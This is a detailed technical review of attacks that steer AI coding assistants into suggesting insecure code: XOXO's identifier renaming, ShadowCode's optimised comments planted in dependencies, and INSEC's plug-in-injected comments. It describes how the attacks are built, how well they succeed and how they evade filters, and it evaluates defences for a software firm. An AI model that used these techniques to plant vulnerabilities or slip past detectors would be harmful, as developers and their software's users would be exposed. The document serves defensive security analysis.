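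Newer models also write insecure code when no attacker is present. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on CWEval. Among the newest flagships, the share of answers that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A team can run the missing control on its own assistant. It can pick a few requests where a security mistake would be serious, write a security test for each, and send every request a few hundred times with the context unchanged and as many times with names changed. If the failure rates are close, the assistant's ordinary mistakes are the bigger problem. If the assistant fails far more often with a particular renaming, it's worth sending that exact version many more times to check whether the name caused the failures or they happened by chance.

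### Why a missing check is hard to spot

Štorek and colleagues publish three of their successes on CWEval-Python in full. In one, GPT 4.1 had to check whether a web address belonged to a given domain. Before the renaming, its code accepted the domain itself or anything ending in a dot followed by the domain. After the renaming, the code left out the dot, so an attacker could register a longer domain ending in the same letters and pass the check. In another, GPT 4.1 stopped rejecting line breaks in text bound for an HTTP header, which lets an attacker add headers. In the third, Claude stopped escaping a username before putting it on a web page, which lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers (cross-site scripting).

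In all three cases, the code works and contains no suspicious command, but a safeguard is missing or one character too weak. A rule-based scanner looks for patterns that are present, and a human reviewer has to remember what should be there. Peng and colleagues show that a scanner can do badly on the first kind of fault. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, has a rule for incomplete checks of web addresses, but it caught only two faulty versions, missed two others that differed slightly, and flagged a correct one.

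Security tests that run the code do much better. Automatic tests caught every vulnerability in the 52.26%, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only when the code fails such a test. But somebody has to write these tests, which requires foreseeing the attack for each function.

The header case also shows that an attacker may not need to do much. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested leave out that check nearly all the time, in every language tested. The main exception was GPT-5, which included it in more than half of its working answers. A renaming that makes GPT 4.1 drop the check therefore moves the model from an unusual answer to the usual one. This also means that a test for the missing check is useful to a defender even if no one ever tries XOXO.

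Reviewers could also try to catch the renaming when it comes in. Štorek and colleagues argue that the changes look natural, citing scores mostly above 97 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity. CodeBLEU compares wording, syntax and data flow, which barely change when one or two names do. It doesn't measure whether a name makes sense. In the three published cases, the new name has nothing to do with what the function or parameter does, and a colleague reading the change might well ask why. The Copilot renaming probably wouldn't seem odd. The researchers didn't test either kind on human reviewers, so they are assuming that XOXO would get past an attentive colleague.

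The renamed file contains no vulnerability for a scan to find. When Chang and colleagues tested their own attack with three AI-based and four static analysers, none reported the targeted weakness in any altered file. Scanning the finished code with Bandit and Semgrep, two static analysers, would have caught every success they counted, because they counted a completion as a success only if one of those tools reported the weakness in it. That count might have missed omissions of the kind that XOXO produced.

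### Defences that were tested and defences that were argued

Štorek and colleagues tested one defence, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further on attacked examples paired with the right answers. They fine-tuned three small classifiers that label functions as defective or not, then attacked them again with GCGS. The attack's success rate rose from 93.18% to 99.35% for CodeBERT and from 94.11% to 99.93% for GraphCodeBERT, though these rises may be due to chance. For CodeT5+ it fell from 97.76% to 87.42%, and the attack needed two and a half times as many queries.

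They conclude that adversarial training is ineffective against XOXO. That is fair for the three classifiers tested, but even before any attack, these answered a yes-or-no question correctly only about 62% of the time. Models with such low accuracy are easy to push into wrong answers, however they were trained. The experiment provides very little evidence about large models that write code, and is not a reason to rule out adversarial training for them.

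The researchers discuss the other defences without measuring them. In one observed case, the Copilot demonstration, XOXO got past GitHub's guard, a filter that screens prompts or answers. The prediction that a stricter guard would block too much legitimate code is plausible but untested. For agents, Chang and colleagues tested the simplest precaution, a sentence in the prompt asking for code free of CWE vulnerabilities. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, the average success rate of their attack fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and it rose in 15 of the combinations.

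Provenance logs would record which files went into each prompt and who wrote those files. After an incident, an investigator could use them to restore a variable's old name and see whether the insecure suggestion disappears, but the logs wouldn't stop an attack. Štorek and colleagues worry about storage costs and that vendors might retire a model before anyone can rerun the prompt.

Origin separation goes further by processing code from different sources independently, so that a contractor's variable names could not affect a colleague's function. The researchers think this will require a much better understanding of how a model uses each part of its prompt. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), which tested planted comments on ten open models, found that the models followed insecure instructions whatever their source, and it also calls for defences that consider where context came from. Neither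 paper offers a working version of such a defence.

Name normalisation replaces descriptive names with neutral ones before the model sees the code. It is the only defence on the list that can guarantee that renaming alone won't change the model's answer at temperature 0. Let *N* be the normalising step, *g* any renaming and *c* the original code. If *N* assigns names by position alone, then *N*(*g*(*c*)) = *N*(*c*), so the model receives the same prompt whatever names the attacker chose. Štorek and colleagues object that models rely on descriptive names and would write worse code without them. That is very likely true, but they don't measure how much worse, and a team might accept some loss for code that handles passwords or payments. The assistant would also have to restore the original names afterwards and leave names from outside libraries unchanged. An attacker could still reorder statements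 or make other meaning-preserving changes, which normalising names would not undo.

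## Testing an assistant against comments planted in dependencies: ShadowCode

ShadowCode was first called TAPI, then TPIA until its latest revision. Yang and colleagues changed the experiments along with the name, so figures from different versions shouldn't be mixed. TAPI, from 2024, tested four models on seven cases and reported success rates of up to 98.3%. The March 2025 version, TPIA, tested three models on 31 cases and reported rates of up to 97.9%. In TAPI, the comments used 53.1% fewer tokens than handwritten ones on average, and 85.7% of cases needed fewer than five optimised tokens, whereas the standard comment in TPIA has twelve. The averages for the three models, the results on commercial products and the defence tests also come from TPIA.

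### From a package to a suggestion

ShadowCode's comment gets from a package or copied code into the assistant's context, and there it changes a suggestion.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the last step on GitHub Copilot. They put the comment inside a small utility function in one file, and a user then called that function from another file. For the next line, Copilot suggested a command that deletes everything on the machine. The user could have accepted it without opening the file that contained the comment.

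The attacker's target consists of a position in the code and the code to insert there. In the deletion case, the position is just after a call to the utility function. The attacker wrote that function, so anyone who uses it reaches the position. In another case, the position is the start of a call that sets up DES encryption, and the code to insert selects ECB, a mode that reveals patterns in the text because it encrypts identical blocks identically. This case is less alarming because DES is an old cipher with a key short enough to guess by brute force, so the developer's code is insecure whatever the assistant suggests.

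The success rates apply only once the comment is in the context and the developer is at the target position. They don't include the chance that anyone installs the package or that the assistant reads it. There is some evidence from a separate attack that planted code can also work when an assistant finds it online. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) hid attack sequences in material that assistants look up on the internet and reports an 84.29% success rate across four models.

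A team can test whether comments in dependencies get into the assistant's requests without running an attack. It can put a unique, harmless word in a comment in an installed package, use a function from that package in its own code, and search the assistant's outgoing requests for the word. The hotel-software firm should repeat this for the patched packages in its repository. If the word never appears, an ordinary package update is unlikely to deliver ShadowCode, though it can still arrive through code that developers paste.

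### How a search builds the comment

Yang and colleagues first write practice files that resemble a victim's. Each file contains the imports that the target code requires and some unrelated code that stands in for the victim's own work, and it ends at the chosen position. They then search for a comment that makes the model continue with the target code. The attacker needs an open model because the search uses the model's gradients.

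It measures progress with a loss, a number that it tries to make as small as possible. If *c* is the practice file, *k* the comment and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ the tokens of the target code, the loss is

*L* = Σᵢ log(1 − *p*(*t*ᵢ | *c*, *k*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁))

The loss falls as the target tokens become more probable. For each token in the comment, the search uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would lower the loss. It tries the most promising ones, keeps any that help, and repeats until the loss stops falling. This took between half an hour and three hours per comment on a single graphics card.

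Each term in the sum assumes that the model has already written the earlier target tokens, which can lead the search to select a worse comment. Suppose the target is two tokens long. One comment gives each token a probability of 50%, so the model writes both a quarter of the time, and the loss is about −1.39. Another comment gives the first token a probability of 1%, and the second 99% if the first is already there. The model then writes both only about 1% of the time, but the loss is about −4.62, so the search would select this comment.

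Yang and colleagues noticed that in the deletion case, success stayed below 20% even when the loss was lower than that of comments that worked. To address this, they give extra weight to the first token or two of the target. This makes sense for a deletion command in particular, because nothing in the surrounding code leads up to it and the first token is the hard one to elicit.

The other addition is keywords, a few tokens in the comment copied from the target code or from the code at the position. They carry part of the message, so the illegible tokens have less to convey. In tests of this feature, the attack could exceed 95% with two keywords. With one it did about 10 percentage points worse, and with none it struggled to reach 80% however wide the search. In the deletion case, a comment with neither keywords nor extra weighting never worked.

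### Results on three open models

Yang and colleagues chose 13 objectives. Three are simple: the weak encryption mode, an obsolete version of the SSL protocol and the deletion command. The other ten are the top ten CWE types on a 2023 list of weaknesses that attackers had exploited. Four of those apply only to C and C++, so there are 13 cases in C/C++ and nine each in Python and Java. The researchers used 14,273 items from existing programming benchmarks to imitate the unpredictable code around a real request.

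The ShadowCode paper compares its attack with two others. One adapts GCG, a gradient search originally developed to jailbreak chatbots, to produce comments as long as ShadowCode's. The other is a readable instruction written by hand.

| Model | No attack | Handwritten comment | Adapted GCG | ShadowCode | ShadowCode minus no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 2B | 12.2% | 18.3% | 44.6% | 82.0% | 69.8 points |
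| CodeGemma 7B | 8.4% | 26.2% | 43.4% | 86.6% | 78.2 points |
| CodeGeeX2 6B | 15.0% | 11.2% | 41.9% | 84.9% | 69.9 points |

The no-attack column shows how often the models write the target code without an attack. XOXO's success rate excludes tasks that the model already got wrong, but ShadowCode's counts every item, so readers need to subtract the no-attack rate themselves. This changes little on average, but it changes some results more. CodeGeeX2 produced the target code for 24.0% of the items in one Java set before the attack and 72.0% after it, so up to a third of that success rate may not be due to the comment.

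The averages also give Python more weight, because it supplies four of the seven sets of items. For Java alone, ShadowCode's success rates on the three models are between 74% and 77%. ShadowCode did worse when the surrounding code was longer and more complicated. In Python, it succeeded 94% to 98% of the time on MBPP, a set of very short exercises, and 74% to 83% of the time on CodeXGLUE, whose items are longer. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the more complex context and say that a longer comment or a wider search can make up for it. Assistants that gather code from many files send far more context than either benchmark does, so the lower range is the better guide to a real project, though it may still be too high.

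The attack rarely worked in some cases. It succeeded at least 20% of the time in 92% of Python cases, 78% of Java cases and 77% of C/C++ cases. An attacker who only wants some vulnerability can pick a case that works, but one who needs a particular fault in a Java program may not be able to get it.

The handwritten comment is a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues limited it to fewer than 30 tokens, although they say that such comments usually need many more, and on CodeGeeX2 it did worse than no attack. Its poor results are little evidence about current assistants, which follow written instructions much better than these small models do. The open models in *Hidden in the Comments* followed readable insecure instructions. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026), misleading comments, documentation and variable names made four older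 models write vulnerable code 10.7 times as often. An attacker today might do well enough without a gradient search, but people would be able to read the comment.

### CodeGeeX and Copilot

Yang and colleagues then tested comments built with the open CodeGeeX2 model in VS Code on the CodeGeeX assistant, which runs an undisclosed version of the same model, and on Copilot, whose model the attacker can't inspect.

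| Language | Open CodeGeeX2 model | CodeGeeX assistant | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 95.0% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| C/C++ | 79.6% | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| Java | 80.8% | 71.7% | 74.4% |

The attack kept most of its effect when transferred to the two products. The TPIA version's conclusion claims success rates above 90% on both "in all threat cases", but only the Python cases reached that rate. On Copilot, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time in roughly four of the 13 C/C++ cases.

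The researchers ran these tests by hand on 620 items, which would be 20 for each of the 31 cases. Five of the six published rates are consistent with that split if each product was tested on all 620. The Python figure for Copilot therefore probably rests on about 180 completions, which is enough to show that the attack transferred. But the researchers give no rate for either product without the comment, so we can't tell how much of each rate is due to the comment. They also drew the items from HumanEval and its translations into other languages, which are short exercises with little other context to weaken the comment's effect.

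The age of the Copilot results is a bigger problem for anyone deciding about a current assistant. Yang and colleagues describe the Copilot they attacked as running on Codex, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence against all six attacks, has the nearest thing to a newer measurement. Without the defence, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 18.3% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and 24.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for ShadowCode, and all three models are among their makers' smaller ones. Still, the lower rates are a reason to test a current product before assuming that attacks on it would succeed 90% of the time.

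### Whether the rest of the code still works

Developers would soon notice a planted comment that spoiled every suggestion, so it matters whether the attacked assistant still writes working code. Jenko and colleagues, who developed INSEC, say that concurrent work by "Yang et al." did not measure this. They almost certainly mean ShadowCode, because the attack they describe, like ShadowCode, uses white-box access to the model and reaches it through retrieved code.

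The TPIA version counts an attack as successful only if the generated code does the same thing as the target code, appears in the right place and follows the language's syntax. These criteria test the malicious code, but they don't show whether the assistant gets the next function right or whether its suggestions change away from the chosen position.

The gap is less serious for ShadowCode than it would be for INSEC, which adds its comment to every request. ShadowCode's comment reaches the model only when the assistant includes the file containing it. A team can check a suspect file by having the assistant complete a few functions that have tests, with the file in the context and then without it, and comparing how many pass.

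### The researchers' own defence tests

Yang and colleagues tried two defences and concluded that neither would do much. The experiments support that less firmly than they suggest.

To test detection, ShadowCode compared CodeGemma 2B's internal representations of 1,640 pieces of code with and without the comment. In a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data, the two groups overlapped almost completely. The plot shows that this particular comparison would not help a defender. But a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a trained classifier would find, and the paper didn't train one. It also compared whole pieces of code, in which a dozen unusual tokens count for little.

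ShadowCode also tests removal by deleting characters from the comment, 5% at a time. The attack still worked well with up to half of the characters gone, then weakened until its success rate matched that of a model under no attack. Slightly garbling comments while keeping them readable is therefore a poor defense, but deleting the whole comment stops this form of the attack.

The attacker can respond by moving the same tokens out of the comment. Yang and colleagues tested them as text assigned to a variable and as text that the program prints:

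| Language | Text in a variable | Printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| C/C++ | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Java | 78.6% | 66.5% |

The paper reports that printing the text instead of putting it in a comment lowers the attack's success rate by 5.6 to 14.6 percentage points. The Java figures are inconsistent, though, because one loss implies a success rate of 84.2% for the comment and the other implies 75.5%. If the higher rate is right, printing the text lowered success in Java by about 18 points, not the 9 that the paper gives. Either way, the attack keeps most of its success rate, and a tool that strips comments would not remove the printed text.

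### Readers, comment strippers and perplexity filters

To a person, the comment looks like garbled text. The published example for the deletion case is a few word fragments in no sensible order. An alert programmer might recognise one of them as the name of the delete command, but the comment doesn't read as an instruction. Yang and colleagues think human inspection is the only feasible way to catch it. They measure how well hidden it is by counting tokens and characters, but they didn't test whether people notice it. A colleague reviewing a thirty-line change would quite likely ask what the odd comment was for, but its length hardly matters in a package with thousands of files that nobody at the firm has ever read.

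A comment stripper has the great advantage of not having to decide whether a comment is malicious. It should change only the copy of the code sent to the model, not the files themselves. To handle the variants too, it would have to replace string literals, which the model often needs.

A perplexity filter should detect nonsense more easily when it scores short passages than when it scores whole files. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 1, which gives a perplexity of about 2.7. Twelve tokens of nonsense with an average of 8 have a perplexity of nearly 3,000 on their own, but adding them to the file raises its perplexity only to about 2.95. Ordinary files differ from one another by more than this increase.

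CodeSentinel gets round this by splitting the code into comments, quoted text, names and suspicious blocks, and scoring each against clean examples of the same type. It runs on a small local model, so it can clean a prompt before the prompt reaches a closed assistant. Cheng and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.85 for ShadowCode, compared with 0.62, 0.54 and 0.32 for three other detectors. F1 combines the share of planted pieces that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

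The comparison somewhat favors CodeSentinel, because the other three detectors were designed to find poisoned code. The detector that scored 0.54, for example, comes from *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and looks for useless code inserted into training data. The 0.85 score is more reliable than the comparison. It stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues set the alarm thresholds without using any ShadowCode examples, so it doesn't come from tuning the detector to this attack.

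Cheng and colleagues measured F1 on paired clean and attacked samples, but a real project is nearly all clean, so the score is a poor guide to how many alarms a team would get. If one of a project's 10,000 comments were planted, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would raise about 100 false alarms. CodeSentinel removes or replaces whatever it flags, so nobody has to read the alarms, but the model loses some harmless text. On MBPP, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 6.23 points after cleaning.

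Attackers can also design attacks to evade detectors. When Cheng and colleagues used attacks optimised to get past the detector from *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, that detector's F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.23 and CodeSentinel's from 0.81 to 0.72. They don't report a version of ShadowCode designed to beat CodeSentinel's scoring. Yang and colleagues admit that their comments lack fluency and propose using a language model to make them more natural. More natural comments would be harder for a filter to find, though perhaps easier for a person to understand.

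Checking the assistant's suggestion avoids the problem of recognising nonsense in the planted text. According to the TPIA version of the paper, the attack gets past static analysis and sandboxes because the planted text does nothing when the program runs. That is true of the file containing the comment, but the attack succeeds only if the code the assistant suggests does what the attacker wants, and Yang and colleagues didn't scan that code. A simple rule can look for a weak encryption mode, an obsolete protocol or a deletion command by name, which it can't do for the missing checks that XOXO produced. Some of the other objectives, such as a missing login check or a C program that uses memory after releasing it, would be harder to catch, and the team would need tests that run the code.

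## Checking the path between editor and model: INSEC

Unlike XOXO and ShadowCode, which leave traces that a reviewer could find in files, INSEC's comment exists only in the request the editor sends. The hotel-software firm therefore has to inspect those requests.

### One comment in every request

Jenko and colleagues, who presented INSEC at a machine-learning conference in 2025, treat a completion request as the code before the cursor (the prefix *p*) and the code after it (the suffix *s*). The attacker's function *f* adds one short comment to the prefix, on the line above the point of completion, and leaves the rest alone. If *G* is the completion service, the developer is in effect using a different one:

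*G′*(*p*, *s*) = *G*(*f*(*p*, *s*))

The attacker wants *G′* to write insecure code where security matters and working code everywhere else, without noticeable delay. The attacker could also do this by sending all requests to their own malicious model, but a model as good and as fast as a commercial one is expensive to run. Adding a few tokens to a request takes almost no time, and the vendor runs the model.

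The demonstration plug-in installs like any other and needs one restart of the editor. After that, the developer sees nothing unusual. In the published example, Copilot normally suggests a database lookup that keeps the user's input separate from the command. With the plug-in installed, it suggests pasting the input into the command, which allows SQL injection. The researchers didn't try to distribute the plug-in, and they informed the model developers 45 days before publishing.

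### Finding a comment that works

The same comment has to work on requests that the attacker has never seen, so INSEC tests a pool of candidate comments on a set of practice tasks. Some of the starting candidates are random tokens, and others come from comparing secure and insecure answers to those tasks. In each round, INSEC makes altered copies by swapping tokens at random, tries every candidate on the tasks, and keeps those that lead the model to write the most insecure completions. It then chooses the final comment using a separate set of tasks. Unlike ShadowCode's gradient search, this method works on a service that returns only text.

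CodeQL was too slow to do the counting, so Jenko and colleagues wrote simple rules that recognise each weakness. A defender could use the same kind of rule on the assistant's suggestions, since an attacker needs a quick way to recognise the fault in order to search for it. But the defender, unlike the attacker, doesn't know which fault to look for.

Most of the final comments are five tokens long, and the longest, for Copilot, has 15. They typically mix words and bits of code with emojis and letters from several alphabets, and few mean anything to a reader. The starting comments produced a vulnerability rate of about 50% on the tuning tasks before any optimisation. In one case, a plain comment made CodeLlama-7B choose an outdated key length every time, and the search kept it unchanged. In another, no starting comment exceeded 14%, and the search reached 63%.

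For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI completion model, the search used at most 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens per weakness, which cost about $5.80 at the prices of the time. For the open models, the researchers estimate that the search takes six hours on a rented GPU and costs $6 to $12.

### Vulnerability rate and pass ratio

Jenko and colleagues measure harm with the vulnerability rate, the share of completions that leave the finished program insecure. With *T* tasks and *m* completions for each, it is

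vulRate(*G*) = (1/*Tm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*(*p*ᵢ + *c*ᵢⱼ + *s*ᵢ)

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th completion of task *i*, and *v* is 1 if the judge finds the program vulnerable and 0 if it doesn't. Like ShadowCode's success rate, it only means something next to the rate for the unattacked model.

The pass ratio measures how well the assistant still works. It builds on pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* completions passes all of a task's tests:

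passRatio@*k* = pass@*k*(*G′*) / pass@*k*(*G*)

If a model solves 80% of tasks at the first try, and 72% once the comment is in place, the pass ratio is 90%.

The tasks for measuring the vulnerability rate cover 16 CWEs in five languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and C/C++), with 12 tasks for each CWE. The researchers used four of the 12 for the search, four for tuning and four for the final test, so the main results come from 64 tasks, with 100 completions for each. They checked the completions with CodeQL, using only the rules that fit the relevant weakness. They also reviewed 50 cases by hand and found that 98% of the reported vulnerabilities were real, but this review gives little information about how many insecure completions CodeQL missed.

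INSEC's test is stronger than XOXO's in one respect, because INSEC's comment has to work on tasks that weren't used to choose it. XOXO runs a new search for each task and succeeds if any of many attempts works.

INSEC's evaluation is weaker because it measures vulnerability and correctness on different tasks. It measures correctness on HumanEval exercises with one line removed, but runs no functional tests on the security tasks, so some of the "vulnerable" completions may be broken code that a developer would throw away. CWEval, the benchmark used in the XOXO experiments, avoids this problem by counting only insecure answers that also work.

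### Results on engines from 2023 and 2024

With the comment in place, the vulnerability rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 22% to 73%, averaged over the 16 CWEs. Jenko and colleagues also attacked Copilot and five open models (StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B and three sizes of StarCoder2). They report increases of around 50 percentage points across all the models, and up to 60.

Every engine lost less than 22% of its normal correctness, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot lost practically none. In a second test, on predicting the next line in real GitHub projects, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct matched the true next line 12% less often than before. Few developers would notice that drop, but the near-zero loss seems to hold only for short exercises.

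The attack's effect varied widely between CWEs, which the averages don't show. For over a third of them, CodeLlama-7B wrote insecure code more than 90% of the time under attack. For cross-site scripting in JavaScript and input validation in Python, the attack didn't raise the rate of insecure code, because the model already wrote it most of the time. The comments' effect on the correctness of CodeLlama's code ranged from almost none to a reduction of a quarter or more.

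Comments built on one model partly work on another. Those built on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised the vulnerability rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to 55% and 59%, about two thirds to three quarters of the increase from a comment built on that model itself. When comments for all 16 weaknesses were used together, the rate was still almost twice that of the unattacked model, though the generated code was correct less often.

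INSEC's results could differ in a real editor for two reasons. The main experiments ran at a temperature of 0.4, and the attack worked better at lower temperatures. Štorek and colleagues measured temperatures of 0 to 0.2 in real assistants, which would help INSEC. However, the security tasks are short, averaging between 9 and 34 lines depending on the CWE. Assistants now send far more context than that, which could weaken the attack, since ShadowCode's comments lost some of their effect when the surrounding code was longer. INSEC's comment has the advantage of being right above the completion point, but the researchers didn't measure its vulnerability rate in large projects.

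The bigger reservation is the age of the systems tested. The INSEC tests used Copilot as it was in June 2024, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The nearest follow-up doesn't help, because it used the same old engine. In *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, Zhao and Geng (2025) had a language model write misleading comments, and the vulnerability rate rose from 18% to 68%. They call this an absolute increase of up to 277.7%, but the absolute increase is 50 percentage points. They also relied partly on language models to judge the code, and in one of their examples GPT-4 found several faults in code that GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct had passed.

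*Hidden in the Comments*, from October 2026, is newer and larger. Ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters completed small web applications containing a comment that stated an insecure goal, and 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions were vulnerable. On ordinary programming tasks, 1.7% to 5.1% were. The gap overstates the comment's effect, because the ordinary tasks offered few opportunities for a security hole. The prompt also told the models to complete the parts that the comments marked, so following the comment was part of the task. In INSEC, the user's request contains no such instruction. The study left out closed and frontier models, and several of the ten are about as old as the ones INSEC attacked.

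There is decent evidence that a short comment could steer the completion engines of 2024, but no good evidence either way about current flagship models. Jenko and colleagues expect more capable models to be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better and the code they write stays more correct under attack. That is reasonable, but newer models may also be better at ignoring a meaningless comment.

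### A perplexity filter, worked through

INSEC's comments look odd, so a filter that flags improbable text might catch them. Jenko and colleagues tested one, along with three simpler defences.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Effect on normal work | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, threshold set for the best F1 | Caught over 89% of attacked requests | Under 29.8% of normal correctness left | No |
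| Perplexity filter, threshold set to spare every benign request | Caught none | No loss | No |
| Comment asking for secure code | Vulnerability rate fell from 76% to 62% | Not reported | No |
| Removal of all comments | Not measured | 89.6% of normal correctness left | No |
| Ban on non-ASCII characters | Vulnerability rate still rose from 17.1% to 73.1% | Not reported | Yes |

On the search and tuning tasks, the first threshold gave the best balance between catching attacked requests and not flagging clean ones. On the test tasks, it caught over 89% of attacked requests. But the filter refuses any request above the threshold, so the programmer gets no completion. On ordinary programming tasks, correctness fell to 29.8% of normal with one try per task and 29.4% with ten, as one would expect if the filter refused the same 70% or so of clean requests every time.

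Suppose the hotel-software firm's developers send 10,000 requests in a day, and a malicious plug-in on one laptop has altered 100 of them. The filter blocks 89 of the altered requests, but also roughly 6,900 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about one in 80 blocked requests was altered, so the developers would soon switch the filter off.

The firm could raise the threshold until the filter flags no benign requests. In the experiment, this meant setting it at the highest perplexity of any benign request, and no attacked request exceeded that level.

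These two settings are extremes, though. A single unusual but harmless file can determine the second threshold, and the researchers don't report how many attacks the filter would catch if it refused, for example, 1% of clean requests. They also set the first threshold using security tasks but measured the losses on HumanEval exercises. Normal perplexity differs between kinds of code, which probably explains part of the losses. A firm that calibrated the filter on its own code might do better.

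Longer requests would make detection harder, because the surrounding code dilutes a few odd tokens, as it does with ShadowCode's comment. The test tasks were very short, so the same filter would probably fall below 89% on the requests a current assistant sends.

Scoring each comment separately avoids the dilution, and deleting a suspicious comment is much less disruptive than refusing the request. Cheng and colleagues' CodeSentinel does both. But any filter also has to withstand attackers who know about it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested perplexity filtering against malicious prose documents planted for a language model to retrieve. These had an average perplexity of 154.1, against 46.6 for clean documents, a much clearer gap than a five-token comment leaves in a long file. An attacker could still get them past the filter with little effort, and the paper calls perplexity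 filtering inadequate as a primary defence.

### Reminders, comment removal and character bans

A reminder to write secure code is very easy to add. In the INSEC test, it was a comment on the line above the attack comment. The attack raised the vulnerability rate by 54 points from 22%, and the reminder undid 14 of those points, about a quarter. This was the best case for the defence, because an attacker could rerun the search with the reminder in place. Chang and colleagues saw a similarly small effect when they asked coding agents to avoid known weaknesses. A reminder that the vendor's server adds after the attack comment might work better, since it would be closer to the completion, but the test didn't cover that.

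To strip comments after the plug-in has added its own, a firm would need a server between its editors and the vendor, or a vendor willing to do it. Jenko and colleagues measured only the resulting loss of correctness, about 10% of the normal level, and think that developers wouldn't accept it. Whether they would depends on the work. Someone who types a comment describing a function and waits for the assistant to write it would lose that feature altogether, but a 10% loss may be acceptable for a module that handles card payments.

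Stripping comments also protects less than it seems to. In a separate test on StarCoder-3B, the researchers put the string directly into the code without a comment symbol. The vulnerability rate fell by only about 6 points, and correctness fell by 11. An attacker who knew that comments were being stripped could accept those losses.

Banning characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation, would catch many of the comments the search normally finds. But an attacker can evade the ban by repeating the search with ASCII characters only. The rate then reached 73.1%, compared with 72.5% for an unrestricted search, and correctness fell very little. The ban would also affect developers who write comments in Chinese, Russian or French.

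A team can scan the suggestion instead of the comment. CodeQL flagged every completion that counted as vulnerable in the final results, but its rules had been chosen in advance for the one weakness that could occur. *Hidden in the Comments* is a better guide to general-purpose screening. Bandit flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable completions, an analysis that traces user input through the program flagged 32.1%, and a small language model acting as judge flagged 71.0%. Together they flagged 78.4%. All three had helped to decide which completions counted as vulnerable, but scoring each one against the judgments of the others lowered the rates by only a few points. False alarms would further reduce the practical value of these screens.

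### Would someone with a malicious plug-in bother?

Nudging an assistant towards less secure code seems an indirect way to do harm when an attacker's plug-in could steal passwords or copy the source code.

Jenko and colleagues argue that the threat is realistic because the attack works on existing commercial services with millions of users, developers tend to accept insecure suggestions, and the attack happens out of sight. They add that plug-in marketplaces do only basic scanning, which attackers can easily evade. These points show that the attack is feasible, but they don't really show that an attacker would prefer it.

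An attacker who controls a plug-in might have reasons to use INSEC rather than steal data. Stolen data has to be sent somewhere, and a connection to an unknown server can expose the theft, whereas INSEC changes a few words in a request that was already going to the vendor. Uninstalling the plug-in also doesn't remove a vulnerability once a developer has accepted the insecure suggestion and the firm has shipped it, and the version history names the developer as its author. An attacker who wants to get into hundreds of hotels through their booking software might value such a vulnerability more than one developer's passwords. He would still have to find out where the vulnerabilities ended up, and he can't be sure there are any.

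The other ways to alter requests weaken the objection less than they seem to. A company that resells access to a commercial model, for example, can alter requests without being able to run commands on anyone's laptop. But it can also alter the answers or add a long, readable instruction to the request, so it has little need for an optimised five-token comment.

On balance the objection holds for most attackers, and INSEC alone wouldn't justify much spending. A firm should control its plug-ins because of the worse things they can do, and that control also makes an INSEC attack less likely to succeed. If the hotel-software firm finds a malicious plug-in, it should change its passwords and, because of INSEC, also review the code that its developers accepted from the assistant while the plug-in was installed.

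### Checks that exploit the fixed comment

INSEC inserts the same string in the same place every time, so it should be easier to detect than ShadowCode or XOXO. This suggests three checks, but none of them has been tested.

Jenko and colleagues propose the first, an alert when a string turns up unusually often. A server that sees the requests could record the line just above the point of completion and count how many different files it appears in. Closing brackets and blank lines will be common, but a comment that appears there in every request from one laptop, and in none from the others, would be very suspicious. The vendor is in the best position to check, since it could find the same string across thousands of customers. An attacker might respond by rotating among 20 comments, at a few dollars each, but each would still appear in 5% of a developer's requests. Adding the comment only to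 requests that look security-related would hide it better, but would need a more complicated plug-in.

The second check is whether the assistant's own files have been altered. The demonstration plug-in changes the installed Copilot extension, so its files no longer match the ones the vendor published. A firm can compute a fingerprint (a hash) of each file on a clean installation and regularly compare it with those on its developers' machines. Jenko and colleagues don't discuss this check. It would catch their plug-in as they describe it, without anyone having to recognise a malicious comment. It would miss an attack by a reseller or an interception further along the route, because the assistant's files would be genuine.

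Comparing the request with the file covers those routes better, if the firm can capture the request late enough. INSEC's comment is in the request but not in the file, so the firm can find it without judging whether it looks strange. The comparison is harder during ordinary work because assistants legitimately add instructions and code from elsewhere and cut long files short, and the developer may have typed something since last saving. A controlled test avoids most of these problems. Someone at the firm opens the same known file on a suspect machine and on a freshly installed one with the same version of the assistant. They request a completion with the cursor in the same place on both, then compare the two captured requests. Any line that appears between the file's own lines in only one request needs an explanation.

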